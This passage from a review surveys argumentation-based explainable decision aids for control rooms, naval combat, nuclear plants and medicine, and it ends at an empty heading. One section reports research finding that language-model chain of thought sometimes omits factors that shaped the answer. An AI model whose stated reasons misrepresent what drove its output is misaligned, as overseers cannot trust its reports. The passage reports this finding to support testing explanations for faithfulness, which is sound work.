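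Powell's later doctoral thesis, *Explainable AI in satellite scheduling* (2026), uses a schedule from a constraint solver and adds language models to generate the explanations. It evaluates the explanations for accuracy, comprehension and language quality.

### How much each argument contributes

In a plain sum like the satellite's, anyone can read off how much each reason adds. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy don't split up so neatly, so researchers have devised separate measures of contribution. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) sets out four:

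- Removal: the claim's final strength minus what it would be without the argument.
- Intrinsic removal: the same, after first cutting off the argument's own attackers and supporters, so that it contributes at its starting score.
- Shapley value, from game theory: the average effect of adding the argument, over every order in which one could add all the arguments.
- Gradient: how quickly the claim's strength changes as the argument's starting score changes slightly.

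For the power line under quadratic energy, where the claim rose from 0.50 to 0.57, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Overload (supporter) | Forecast (attacker) |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, intrinsic or not | +0.14 | −0.13 |
| Shapley value | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Gradient, per unit of starting score | +0.30 | −0.30 |

The right measure depends on what the operator wants to know. An operator who has learned that the forecast is worthless needs the removal figure, which shows that the claim rises to about 0.70 without the forecast and crosses the threshold of 0.6. If the load meter might be reading slightly high, the gradient is more useful. Of the measures in the table, only the Shapley values add up to the actual change of 0.07, so they are suitable for showing how much each reason contributes to the result. They also take the most computation, because the number of groups to evaluate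 doubles with each extra argument. With 20 arguments bearing on a claim, there are more than 500,000 groups to evaluate for each argument.

All four measures can mislead when arguments overlap. Suppose two meters both show the overload, each meter's argument has strength 1, and the software uses DF-QuAD. Together the arguments raise the claim's strength from 0.5 to 1. Either argument alone would do the same, so removing one changes nothing, and the removal measure gives each a contribution of zero. An operator might conclude that the meters were irrelevant.

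Measuring groups of arguments helps with this. Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2026) extend the measures to sets in *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*. They give an example in which two arguments each lower a claim's strength on their own but raise it together. They suggest grouping the arguments that come from one participant in a discussion. In a control room, the natural group would be all the arguments that depend on the same sensor, since an operator loses them together when the sensor fails. They also show that, of the group measures they studied, only plain removal always matches the effect of actually taking the arguments out.

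### Where the starting scores come from

Developers have taken starting scores from expert judgement, fixed criteria, users' votes, critics' reviews and the internal values of neural networks. Recent systems also use language models to supply both arguments and scores. The source matters because different scores can reverse the decision. When Civit and colleagues gave all six arguments in the feeding example a starting score of 0.5, quadratic energy produced 0.505 for fast feeding and 0.5 for slow. Raising the safety arguments to 0.75 and lowering the enjoyment arguments to 0.25 reversed the ranking, with 0.54 for slow feeding and 0.45 for fast.

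Oren and Yun (2025), in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, argue that people struggle to give an argument an exact starting score and often confuse that score with the argument's strength once other arguments are considered. For example, a grid engineer might give the forecast a starting score of 0.4 because the overload seems more important. The rule would then count the overload against the forecast a second time.

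Oren and Yun address this by asking the expert for a range of final strengths and working backwards to possible starting scores. Their software can also detect impossible answers. Under one of the rules they study, if an attacker ends up at 0.8 or more, its target can't end above about 0.56, so an expert who wants the target between 0.6 and 0.7 has to reconsider. Civit and colleagues only ask the user to rank the arguments and mark any large gaps in importance, and their software spaces the scores accordingly. This is easier for the user, but the builder still has to choose the highest and lowest scores and the size of a large gap, and those choices sometimes reversed the decision in their experiments.

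A single score can also mix two judgements. Yin and colleagues describe the starting score as prior belief in an argument, and let builders put a separate weight on each attack or support to express its relevance. This distinction is useful for the power line because a forecast may be very reliable but have little bearing on this particular line.

The claim also needs a starting score, and the seemingly neutral choice of 0.5 can reduce accuracy. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, had language models predict the outcomes of debates and discussions, using 2,186 test cases and a version of DF-QuAD. Accuracy was 74.75% when every claim started at 0.5 and 78.41% when claims started from a separate model's estimate. That estimate alone was 76.99% accurate, so adding the arguments helped a little. But in cases where the estimate was confident,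 weighing the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Although the study did not test control room decisions, it shows that adding arguments to a good initial estimate can make it worse.

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the arguments prove correct, so about 80% of arguments scored 0.8 should be correct. Few builders of weighted graphs check this. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes its strengths as "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". In such a system, a final strength of 0.70 doesn't mean a 70% chance that relieving the line is right, so an operator can't multiply it by the cost of a blackout, as the chemical plant aid multiplies its probabilities by costs. Calibrating the starting scores wouldn't be enough, because neither DF-QuAD nor quadratic energy follows the laws of probability. The builders would have to check the final strengths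 against a record of past decisions, but serious grid failures are too rare to provide much data.

Uncalibrated scores can also distort comparisons. If one engineer gives every plausible argument 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the first engineer's arguments will tend to win. *ARGORA* (2026) warns that extreme scores can outweigh the attacks and supports, while inflated ones make arguments hard to tell apart. *ART* (2026) addresses inconsistent scales by comparing arguments in pairs and adjusting their scores according to which ones win.

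A weighted graph can also count the same evidence twice. If a second alarm based on the same load meter is added as another supporter at 0.8, quadratic energy raises the claim from 0.57 to 0.80, well past the threshold, although nobody has learned anything new about the line. Unlike DeLP, a weighted graph counts reasons by design, so its builders have to merge arguments that share a source.

If calibration isn't feasible, the builders can at least work out how wrong a score would have to be to change the advice. With the overload at 0.8 and a threshold of 0.6, the advice under DF-QuAD is to relieve the line as long as the forecast scores no more than 0.6. Under quadratic energy, the limit is 0.3. Engineers who can't agree whether the forecast should score 0.4 or 0.5 don't need to, because switching between those scores doesn't change the advice under either rule. Showing the operator the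 limit would probably be more useful than showing a strength of 0.70.

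## Answering an operator's objections

Knowing how far a score can move before the advice changes helps an operator who roughly agrees with the advice more than one who expected something else entirely. Operators probably often expect something else, since air traffic controllers tend to compare an aid's advice with the solution they already prefer. *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control* (Irandoust and Benaskeur, 2006) describes a decision aid for warships designed around this situation. Its evidence is a design and worked examples.

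### A surprising order of fire

The naval aid recommends which approaching objects to fire at and in what order. It ranks the objects by threat and, separately, by when the ship should engage them. Navies commonly plan from the threat ranking and consider the ship's limitations later, so an operator will probably expect the two rankings to match.

Suppose two anti-ship missiles are approaching, and the aid recommends engaging missile X first even though missile Y is more threatening. Irandoust and Benaskeur call this an expectation failure, meaning the system's solution differs from the one the user predicted. They attribute it to the number of constraints involved. People can consider only a few at a time, so the operator's plan may look better than the recommended one but break a constraint the operator overlooked.

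The software gives each object an engageability score E, which is higher when the ship has more options against that object. It scores a sequence by multiplying:

E(Y, then X) = E(Y now) × E(X after engaging Y)

E(X, then Y) = E(X now) × E(Y after engaging X)

With made-up numbers, the ship might have three options against Y if it counters Y first but none against X afterwards, which gives 3 × 0 = 0. If it counters X first, it might have two options against X and one against Y afterwards, which gives 2 × 1 = 2, so only this order is feasible. If both orders had positive scores, the comparison would be less convincing, because more options aren't necessarily better ones.

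### Toulmin's six elements

Irandoust and Benaskeur first set out the case for "X first" using a model of argument by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. It has six elements:

- Data: both missiles are hostile and Y is more threatening, but only the order X, then Y is feasible.
- Claim: engage X, then Y.
- Warrant, which licenses the step from data to claim: by the time the ship has engaged Y, X will have entered the blind zone of the fire control radar. If the ship engages X first, Y will still be in view afterwards.
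- Backing, which supports the warrant: the ship needs surface-to-air missiles to stop these threats, and those missiles need the radar to guide them.
- Qualifier, which gives the force of the inference: the data "support" the claim.
- Rebuttal, which names an exception: unless the ship is much less likely to destroy X than Y.

Irandoust and Benaskeur find Toulmin's model insufficient, partly because its warrant is a general law, whereas the operator needs specific facts about this radar and these missiles. The backing is of little use to an operator who wants to know which factors the system considered. More importantly, an operator could accept all six elements and still disagree. For example, X will enter the blind zone only if the ship stays on course, so the operator may ask why the ship shouldn't turn. The rebuttal doesn't help, because it lists an exception that the argument's maker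 thought of, and the model has no place for what the audience believes.

### Argument, objection and response

They therefore add a sequence of argument, objection and response. The argument is that X will enter the blind zone, the objection is that the ship could turn, and the response might be that there isn't enough time. This has the same structure as the nitrogen tank example, where one argument defended another by attacking the objection to it, but the naval software tries to predict what a particular person will object to and prepares responses in advance.

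While searching for a plan, the software discards options that would break a constraint and stores those constraints in a database. If the operator asks why the ship isn't engaging Y, the software can look up the constraints that engaging Y would break. This explanation is faithful about why the option was infeasible, because it reports the constraints that eliminated it.

Some constraints are relaxable, meaning that the crew may be able to do something about them:

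| Constraint | Can the crew relax it? |
|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | No |
| Ammunition available | No |
| Lethality of the weapon | No |
| Suitability of the weapon for the threat | No |
| Availability of supporting equipment | Yes, by freeing it |
| Damage | Yes, by repair |
| Assignment to another target | Yes, by reassigning |
| Range, blind zones and obstructions | Yes, by waiting or moving |
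| Predicted performance | Yes, by waiting |

A constraint that the crew can't relax is a stronger reason to reject an option because it is sufficient by itself. If the rules of engagement forbid firing at Y, turning the ship won't help. A constraint that the crew can relax rules out an option only if the software can also show that each way of relaxing it would fail.

*Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (Borg and Bex, 2024) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones. A reason is sufficient for rejecting something if no other reason is needed, and necessary if the rejection always depends on it. The rules of engagement are sufficient for rejecting an attack on Y. If the ship has also run out of suitable ammunition, neither reason is necessary, so an operator who obtains permission to fire still can't attack Y.

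Relaxable constraints can also rule out an action only in combination. In one of Irandoust and Benaskeur's examples, Y is in the blind zone of the only available radar, and the ship's other radar is busy with another target. Neither fact alone prevents the ship from engaging Y, because solving either problem could give it a radar for the engagement, so a complete explanation has to mention both.

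The software shows up to a fixed number of arguments before the operator objects. If there are constraints that the crew can't relax, it shows only those. Otherwise it shows the relaxable constraints that the operator seems most likely to raise. In the radar example the limit is two, so it shows both facts. It then gives further reasons one at a time if the operator keeps objecting. If the operator suggests waiting for Y to leave the blind zone, the software might respond that Y will also leave the weapon's range. If the operator suggests moving the ship, it might respond that an obstacle is in the way, or that moving would put more threatening objects in the blind zone.

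Irandoust and Benaskeur say that the user can't object to an argument from the rules of engagement. But an operator can dispute the facts behind it, for instance by pointing out that the system has misidentified the target. The ammunition count could also be out of date. In all the objections they list, the operator asks for a way around a constraint and never disputes the data. They were doing a similar analysis for the threat ranking, which might have covered some of these disputes.

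They defined the engageability assessment, set out the architecture of the argument module and worked through examples by hand, but they report no working software and no trial with operators. The whole system was still "under design for implementation for the Canadian Navy", so their conclusion that the approach can be very effective is a prediction.

### Why this and not that?

Looking up broken constraints doesn't help when both options are feasible and differ only in the strength of the reasons for them. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, cover this case for weighted argument graphs. Most earlier measures explain the strength of one claim, whereas theirs explain the gap between two. In the version based on removal, the contribution of an argument c to "X rather than Y" is

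Φ(c) = [σ(X) − σ(Y)] − [σ′(X) − σ′(Y)],

where σ is the final strength with c in the graph and σ′ is the final strength without it. This equals c's contribution to X minus its contribution to Y.

To apply this to the missiles, suppose that X only might enter the blind zone, so that both orders are feasible. Both options start at 0.5, the rule is DF-QuAD, and the other scores are made up:

- Range: both missiles are hostile and within range. Score 0.8, supports both options.
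- Blind zone: X may disappear from the radar while the ship engages Y. Score 0.8, supports "X first" and attacks "Y first".
- Threat: Y is more threatening. Score 0.5, supports "Y first" and attacks "X first".

"X first" ends at 0.73 and "Y first" at 0.55, a gap of 0.18. Removing each argument in turn gives these contributions:

| Argument | To "X first" | To "Y first" | To "X rather than Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
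| Range | +0.08 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| Blind zone | +0.08 | −0.40 | +0.48 |
| Threat | −0.25 | +0.05 | −0.30 |

An explanation of "X first" alone would make range and the blind zone look equally important. Comparing it with "Y first" shows that the blind zone is decisive, since "Y first" would lead by 0.30 without it. Range supports both options, but Y slightly more. If an operator asked "why not Y?", the software could answer in one line that the blind zone outweighs Y's greater threat. It could add that "Y first" would lead if the threat argument scored above 0.8, which gives the operator something specific to dispute.

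Yin and colleagues also prove that the contribution to "X rather than Z" equals the contribution to "X rather than Y" plus the contribution to "Y rather than Z". The software therefore doesn't have to analyse every pair of options separately, which saves computation when a grid operator has dozens of possible remedies.

In a computer experiment, Yin and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to be racially biased when predicting the risk of reoffending. They took 141 cases where changing only the person's race changed the prediction from medium to low. Among eight inputs, race ranked 5.16 in importance on average in explanations of "medium", but 2.62 in contrastive explanations of "medium rather than low". So explaining an option in isolation can hide a reason that changes the outcome. The researchers still plan to test whether contrastive explanations improve people's understanding.

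A contrastive explanation also requires the software to identify the alternative the operator has in mind. It could prompt the operator for it or, like the naval aid, predict it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment on recommending exercises. People learned more when the explanation compared the AI's choice with their predicted choice than when it covered only the AI's choice, and their decisions were no less accurate. Accuracy and learning were similar whether the software predicted their choice or prompted them for it. Predicting a stressed operator's choice from a radar picture may be much harder.

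### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that contrastive explanation is still a form of persuasion, because it gives only evidence for the recommended option and against the others. Miller proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, which doesn't necessarily recommend anything. It can filter out unlikely options, and it shows the evidence for and against any option the person wants to consider.

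In the missile example, the operator might start with "Y first" and see that range and threat are reasons for it and the blind zone is a reason against it. The operator could then look at "X first" and see Y's greater threat as a reason against it. The arguments are the same as before, but the operator chooses which option to examine, and the case against "X first" is as visible as the case for it.

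In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose using weighted argument graphs for evaluative AI, partly because users could then challenge individual arguments and scores. Miller had warned that showing a probability for each option might fix people's attention on the most likely one, much as a recommendation does. The 2026 proposal seems to bring back some of this problem because it ranks the options by final strength. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the idea on users. Working evaluative AI tools exist, such as the one for skin cancer images in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), but that one calculates evidence from probabilities instead of an argument graph.

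Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared evaluative AI with recommendations in an experiment on 302 members of the public. Participants judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it, while another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The software measured evidence by

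log [P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not the hypothesis)],

which is positive if the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative if it counts against it.

| Measure | Recommendation | Evidence for each option |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

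The evidence group also did slightly better on a score that combines accuracy with confidence. However, the AI was designed to be wrong about half of the 12 houses, and a control room is unlikely to keep an aid that inaccurate. If people behaved the same way with a better aid, and following wrong advice were as bad as rejecting right advice, showing evidence would lead to fewer mistakes only if the aid was wrong more than about 24% of the time. In practice, people would probably behave differently with a more reliable aid, and following wrong advice may be far worse. Still, these results are not a strong argument for removing recommendations from an aid that is usually right.

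### Under time pressure

The naval design suits decisions that an operator must make in seconds. The software prepares its reasons in advance, shows only a few, and stops at one if that is enough. The operator has to do more with evaluative AI. Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions where people have time to explore the options, and doubts that it will reduce mental effort. It therefore seems better suited to planning a satellite manoeuvre than to stopping a missile. Le and colleagues found no significant difference in time, but their participants had only three options and no emergency.

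*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested an aid for choosing where to land in an emergency, with 32 professional pilots in a simulator. One version recommended airports once an emergency had begun. Another highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight and never made a recommendation, which is close to evaluative AI. Pilots with only recommendations were no faster than pilots with only highlights. When a passenger had a simulated heart attack, pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with only recommendations, although with eight pilots in each group this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

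Many of the pilots who had both evidence about each option and a recommendation had already planned where to go in an urgent case, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their plan. Preparation helped less when an engine failed, because the aircraft had moved on during the several minutes it took to deal with the engine. A control room could also show evidence about each option while things are quiet and add a recommendation when a decision becomes urgent, though this wouldn't help with a missile that appears without warning.

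### When the operator is right

Irandoust and Benaskeur treat an operator's disagreement mainly as a lack of confidence or understanding. They want the system to convince the operator, and it starts with the most persuasive responses to the objections it ranks as most likely. But suppose the software's record is out of date, and the operator knows that the second radar is about to become free. The software would display that the radar is busy. If the operator suggested waiting, it could add that Y will soon be out of range. Both responses sound reasonable, and an operator with seconds to decide might give in.

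The design makes this worse because the database holds reasons against the operator's plan but not against the system's own recommendation. Irandoust and Benaskeur also do not describe how a good objection would change the recommendation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises earlier studies of conversational AI in which advisers that could answer objections improved people's reliance compared with fixed explanations, but could also lead people to follow wrong advice.

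If operators can change the calculation, they may adjust it until it supports what they already prefer. Zhang and colleagues let pilots edit the criteria behind the recommendations. When their favourite airport was missing, some pilots relaxed the criteria until it appeared, then took this as confirmation of their choice. One pilot couldn't make it appear and reconsidered, which is a better response to disagreement with the system.

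Evaluative AI doesn't remove the risk of persuasion either. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

In an inquiry dialogue, an objection is information that could change the conclusion. The participants pool what they know to establish whether something is true, whereas in a deliberation they try to influence a decision about what to do. In some inquiry systems, the participants build a dialectical tree together, so the operator could add what they know about the radar and defeat the system's argument.

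Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, developed an inquiry protocol for medical experts that distinguishes three requests that might all sound like "why?". Participants ask for an explanation when they accept a claim but don't understand why it is true, for a justification when they disagree with it, and for a clarification when a term is unclear. In their invented example, one expert diagnoses depression and another asks for a justification. A third points out that the patient lacks the usual headaches and back pain, and proposes an underactive thyroid instead. The first expert concedes and suggests blood tests.

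Shaheen and colleagues built a prototype web application, and a small early study with medical experts suggested that it met their needs for working together. But the example dialogue takes 19 turns, and Irandoust and Benaskeur had already ruled out genuine dialogue for naval combat because there isn't time. A shorter version might still work there. The operator could enter one fact, such as "second radar free in ten seconds", and the software could recompute the recommendation instead of giving more arguments for the old one.

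## Reasons drawn from plant models and language models

Software that recomputes its advice still needs arguments to start from. People wrote the runway program's rules by hand, but a power station has thousands of components, so some developers derive the reasons from a model of the plant, learn them from examples or have a language model write them. This saves a lot of work but makes it harder to tell whether the reasons on the screen are the ones that produced the advice. The published evidence for these systems comes mostly from replayed data, benchmarks and demonstrations.

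### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Developers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the inputs and running the computation again. Suppose an aid recommends more nitrogen "because the tank pressure is falling". Two checks are useful:

1. Change the stated reason. Give the software the same data but with steady pressure. If it still recommends more nitrogen, the falling pressure may have played no part.
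2. Keep the stated reason and change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the pump speed. If the advice changes, the explanation left out something that mattered.

The first check can mislead when reasons overlap, as with the two meters on the overloaded power line, so the tester has to change overlapping reasons together. Advice can pass the checks and still be wrong, because a faithful explanation can contain a false premise.

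Language models often fail the second check. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) cites research in which chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, sometimes left out factors that had affected the answer. When a fixed rule computes the advice from scored arguments, a complete list of the arguments and their scores passes both checks for that step, but it doesn't explain where the arguments and scores came from.

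### Replaying the Three Mile Island accident

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in the United States partly melted after the main water supply to its steam generators failed. Someone had left the valves for the backup supply closed, and the crew took 8 minutes to open them. Meanwhile, a relief valve had opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, so coolant escaped. The control room light for this valve showed only that its solenoid had no power, which made the valve appear closed. The crew didn't stop the leak for more than two hours.

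Hanna, Trieu and colleagues (2020), in *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering*, replayed data from the accident through a program that diagnoses faults and recommends actions. They used answer set programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that the rules justify. The program has 20 general rules and almost 146,000 facts, many of them readings of 16 variables. It works in four steps:

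1. It turns the last minute of readings and operator actions into facts, each with a time.
2. It infers conditions that no instrument measures. At 901 seconds, the pressure in one cooling loop was 1,213 psi. Water at that temperature boils below 1,258 psi, so the program concluded that steam had formed, which the crew had not realised.
3. It compares what the crew attempted with what happened. The record shows an attempt to close the relief valve at 11 seconds, but the pressure kept falling, so the program concluded that the valve was stuck open.
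4. It recommends actions. At 16 seconds, it recommended closing a second valve that would have stopped the leak. The crew closed that valve at 8,521 seconds.

For each conclusion, the software can draw a graph that traces it back to the facts and rules behind it. The graph uses the same rules that produced the advice, so the explanation is faithful, but some links may be missing because the solver simplifies the program first. Hanna and colleagues chose to show every possible explanation instead of only the most likely one, because people at the time had not thought of a stuck relief valve.

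One of the paper's examples also shows a mistake. At 1,201 seconds, the program recommends opening a backup water valve because, according to the graph, the valve is closed and nobody has tried to open it. The program infers that the valve is closed from a lack of water in its loop, and infers the lack of water from a stopped pump and a steam generator level of 20 cm, below the minimum of 30. But the crew had opened that valve at 499 seconds, almost 12 minutes earlier. The program missed this because it only inferred the valve's position, and its rule ignores attempts older than a set limit. The paper also states that this recommendation stopped once the valve was open, which contradicts the example. Still, an operator who saw the graph could find the false premise at once.

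That graph shows what should be done. The program is less helpful at explaining why something happened. It explains a pump stopping by reporting that the pump's flow was 100 at the start and 0 a second later. The program uses these values to determine that the pump stopped, but an operator would probably want to know what stopped it.

The program is closely related to argumentation. A condition such as "nobody has tried to open it" holds only in the absence of contrary information, so a counterargument could attack it. But the program doesn't build arguments that attack each other or compare their strength, so it isn't argumentation in the strict sense.

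The replay is weak evidence that the program would have prevented the accident. Hanna and colleagues took the rules from reports on the accident and chose the variables partly for their relevance to it. Engineers writing rules in 1978 might have left out the stuck valve too.

### A physics-based diagnosis in a language model's words

Diagnostic aids for nuclear plants are older than today's language models. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2014) describes a display that could report a 99.9% probability of a leak in a particular loop and open the matching procedure. Three licensed operators and an instructor liked the display in a demonstration, but the demonstration did not test their decisions.

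An operator may want to ask such a system why it suspects one fault and not another. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024), from Argonne National Laboratory, describes combining a diagnostic tool called PRO-AID with the language model GPT-4 to answer such questions. PRO-AID holds equations that the readings should satisfy if nothing is wrong, for example that the heat one stream loses equals the heat another gains. The difference between the two sides of an equation is a residual. Each fault disturbs its own set of residuals, so the pattern of disturbed residuals indicates which fault occurred. A Python program called the Symbolic Engine stores which sensors and faults affect which residuals. It adds this information and the latest results to GPT-4's prompt, and GPT-4 writes the answer.

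In the demonstration, staff at a liquid sodium test facility added 10 °C to the output of one temperature sensor, TC 117. About a minute later, five residuals, all of which use that sensor, became significant, and the pattern matched a fault in TC 117. A fault in its neighbour, TC 114, would not have explained the pattern, because one of the five, R3, uses a calculated value in place of TC 114.

GPT-4 named the right fault. Its explanation for rejecting the others was that they would have triggered a different set of residuals. This is true but, unlike the comparison with R3, doesn't explain why any particular fault was rejected. Its list of rejected faults also jumps from F4 to F7. F6 is the diagnosed fault, but it is unclear from the paper whether F5 exists. An operator would have the same difficulty telling a harmless gap in the numbering from a missing fault.

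It isn't entirely clear whether PRO-AID or GPT-4 determines the diagnosis. PRO-AID can identify the fault by logic, in which case GPT-4 only puts the result into words, but Dave and colleagues also describe GPT-4 as deducing the fault. In another function, GPT-4 judged from statistics whether a single sensor was healthy. It reported that the readings from TC 119, which was working, were becoming less consistent, and then concluded that the sensor was normal. The conclusion was right, but no fixed rule connects it to the stated evidence.

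The operator could therefore get a logical deduction and a language model's answer through the same interface. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a similar split in a nuclear application, which either runs diagnostic tools on its information about the plant or puts that information into the language model's prompt, depending on the question. Such systems should at least label which answers the tools computed.

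PRO-AID, another related method, checks readings for consistency instead of weighing arguments. The published demonstration with GPT-4 covers one fault in one sensor.

### Reasons in the order operators need them

A correct diagnosis may be of little use if the crew can't find the reasons for it in time. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a screen that arranges the output of AI diagnostic models to match an operator's reasoning. They based the order on an NRC method for analysing human error and on the decision ladder, Jens Rasmussen's account of the steps between noticing an alarm and choosing an action. The screen leads the operator through four questions:

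1. What is happening? The screen names the likeliest abnormal condition. The operator can open a list of other candidates with confidence levels.
2. How urgent is it? A panel shows the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically.
3. What is causing it? A plant diagram colours each system red, orange or yellow according to how much it contributed to the diagnosis.
4. Does the diagnosis hold up? A table shows which of the conditions for starting the relevant procedure are true, and the screen flags faulty instruments.

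The operator can select an item at any stage to see the readings and trends behind it.

The colours are the stated reasons for the diagnosis, but Cho and Lee don't specify how to calculate the contributions, and the colours' faithfulness depends on that method. A developer could test the colours by changing the readings from a red system and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

The conditions in the table come from the procedure and current readings, so they are a separate check on the diagnosis. If the model diagnosed a leak with high confidence but most of the conditions for the leak procedure were false, the table would in effect be a counterargument. An argument-based aid would represent this conflict and compute which side wins. Cho and Lee's module leaves the operator to resolve it, so the module too is a related method rather than an argument-based one. They plan to connect the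 module to a plant simulator and test it with operators.

### Letting a language model write the arguments

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model inside a true argumentation system. The language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, then scores each. DF-QuAD, one of the rules for weighted argument graphs, computes the claim's final strength, and the software labels the claim true if the strength is above 0.5. A larger version adds one argument for and one against each of the first two arguments, so the graph has seven nodes, including the claim.

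Freedman and colleagues call the resulting explanation faithful because the final strength follows from the arguments and scores. But one of those scores is the claim's own starting score, which can affect the result more than the arguments do. In their opening example, about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporter scores 0.85, the attacker scores 0.70 and the claim ends at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the arguments raised it by only 0.04. An explanation that listed the two arguments but not the starting score would omit most of the reason for the result.

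They tested several versions on sets of 500 claims. The table shows two of the results, using one layer of arguments:

| Method | GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | GPT-4o, medical exam claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78% | 85% |
| Chain of thought | 79% | 85% |
| Arguments, with the claim starting at the model's own estimate | 81% | 83% |
| Arguments, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 74% | 74% |

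Judging the medical claims by the arguments alone lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. Starting from the model's own estimate recovered most of that loss, but nothing in the graph explains the estimate. The models are now old, and newer ones might write and score arguments much better.

The design makes errors easier to correct. In one example, the software wrongly labelled a claim false because an argument against it had a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5, on the grounds that the argument was fallacious, changed the label to true. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application of the method in which users can change scores with a slider, add arguments, or upload documents for the model to draw on. The application is a prototype for yes-or-no decisions, and the paper reports no user study.

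### Preparing the arguments in advance

Writing new arguments during an emergency would be slow, and nobody would have time to review them. Dejl, Williams and Toni's ArgEval system has a language model write general arguments beforehand. They applied it to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read four clinical guidelines, listed the possible treatments and built a weighted argument graph for each. Every argument below the top claim has a condition, such as a limit on how well the patient can function. A language model extracts the relevant facts from a written description of a particular patient. The software then removes arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD scores each treatment.

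This arrangement could suit a control room. Engineers could review the general arguments in advance, and the software could often check the arguments' conditions against sensor readings without a language model.

The test used 360 invented patient descriptions and nine treatments. An oncologist helped to write the rules that labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The table shows how often each method's score matched the label, using two small language models:

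| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 88% | 86% |
| New arguments for each patient, best version | 87% | 86% |
| ArgEval, best version | 85% | 88% |
| ArgEval, worst version | 44% | 63% |

ArgEval can match a language model used alone, but its accuracy depends heavily on the settings. It had eight versions for each model, and picking the best one after the test probably overstates its accuracy. The measure is also lenient. Scores from 0.5 to 1 match "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 match "maybe" and 0 to 0.5 match "not recommended", so if the limits are inclusive, a score of exactly 0.5 matches all three. A separate measure of how well the methods ranked the treatments reduces this problem.

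Correcting one patient's result improved the results for many others. Dejl and colleagues chose a version that matched 80% of the labels and found two mistakes in that patient's case. The graph for a high dose of radiotherapy had two good arguments that a lower dose suits elderly patients better, but four supporting arguments outweighed them, so the researchers adjusted the scores. The graph for surgery had the right arguments against operating, but the language model failed to apply them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of the facts to extract.

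After these changes, the system matched 88% of the labels. This kind of correction suits the test set, because a third of the patients have a tumour in the thalamus. Real plant faults would probably vary more. A mistaken correction would also spread to other cases as easily as a correct one.

### Learning the rules from examples

ARES, a perfume recommender, learns its rules from a user's likes and dislikes. Felici, De Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentation-based Explainable Recommender System with ARES*, use assumption-based argumentation, in which one argument attacks another by proving the contrary of one of its assumptions. This is argumentation in the strict sense. In a simple example, the user likes a perfume that contains rose and dislikes one that contains jasmine:

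1. The software records the liked perfume as a fact.
2. It generalises this to a rule that the user likes perfumes with a floral ingredient.
3. The rule wrongly accepts the disliked perfume, because jasmine is floral too. The software adds an assumption that the ingredient is not an exception.
4. It learns that jasmine is an exception.

A control room aid could learn in a similar way from cases where an action was right or wrong. But two examples can't show that jasmine was the problem, since the user might have disliked something else about the perfume. Serious plant accidents are rare, so an aid that learned from them would often have to guess why an action was right or wrong.

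The learned arguments also determine only part of the final ranking:

Ranking = 0.5 × C + 0.5 × R,

where C depends on the number of learned rules that support the perfume and R combines other factors, such as its ratings and how well it matches the request. The explanation traces the rules, so it can faithfully explain why the user should like a perfume but not why that perfume ranked above another. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then rewrites the trace in plain language. Felici and colleagues describe the result as guaranteed to be faithful, but the guarantee covers the trace, whereas only the prompt keeps the model's wording close to it. Fixed sentence templates would be duller and probably safer in a control room.

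ARES was also less accurate than standard recommenders on one important test, which was to recover an item hidden from a user's profile. ARES ranked the hidden item in its top five 42% of the time, compared with about 80% for the standard methods.

### What three safeguards miss

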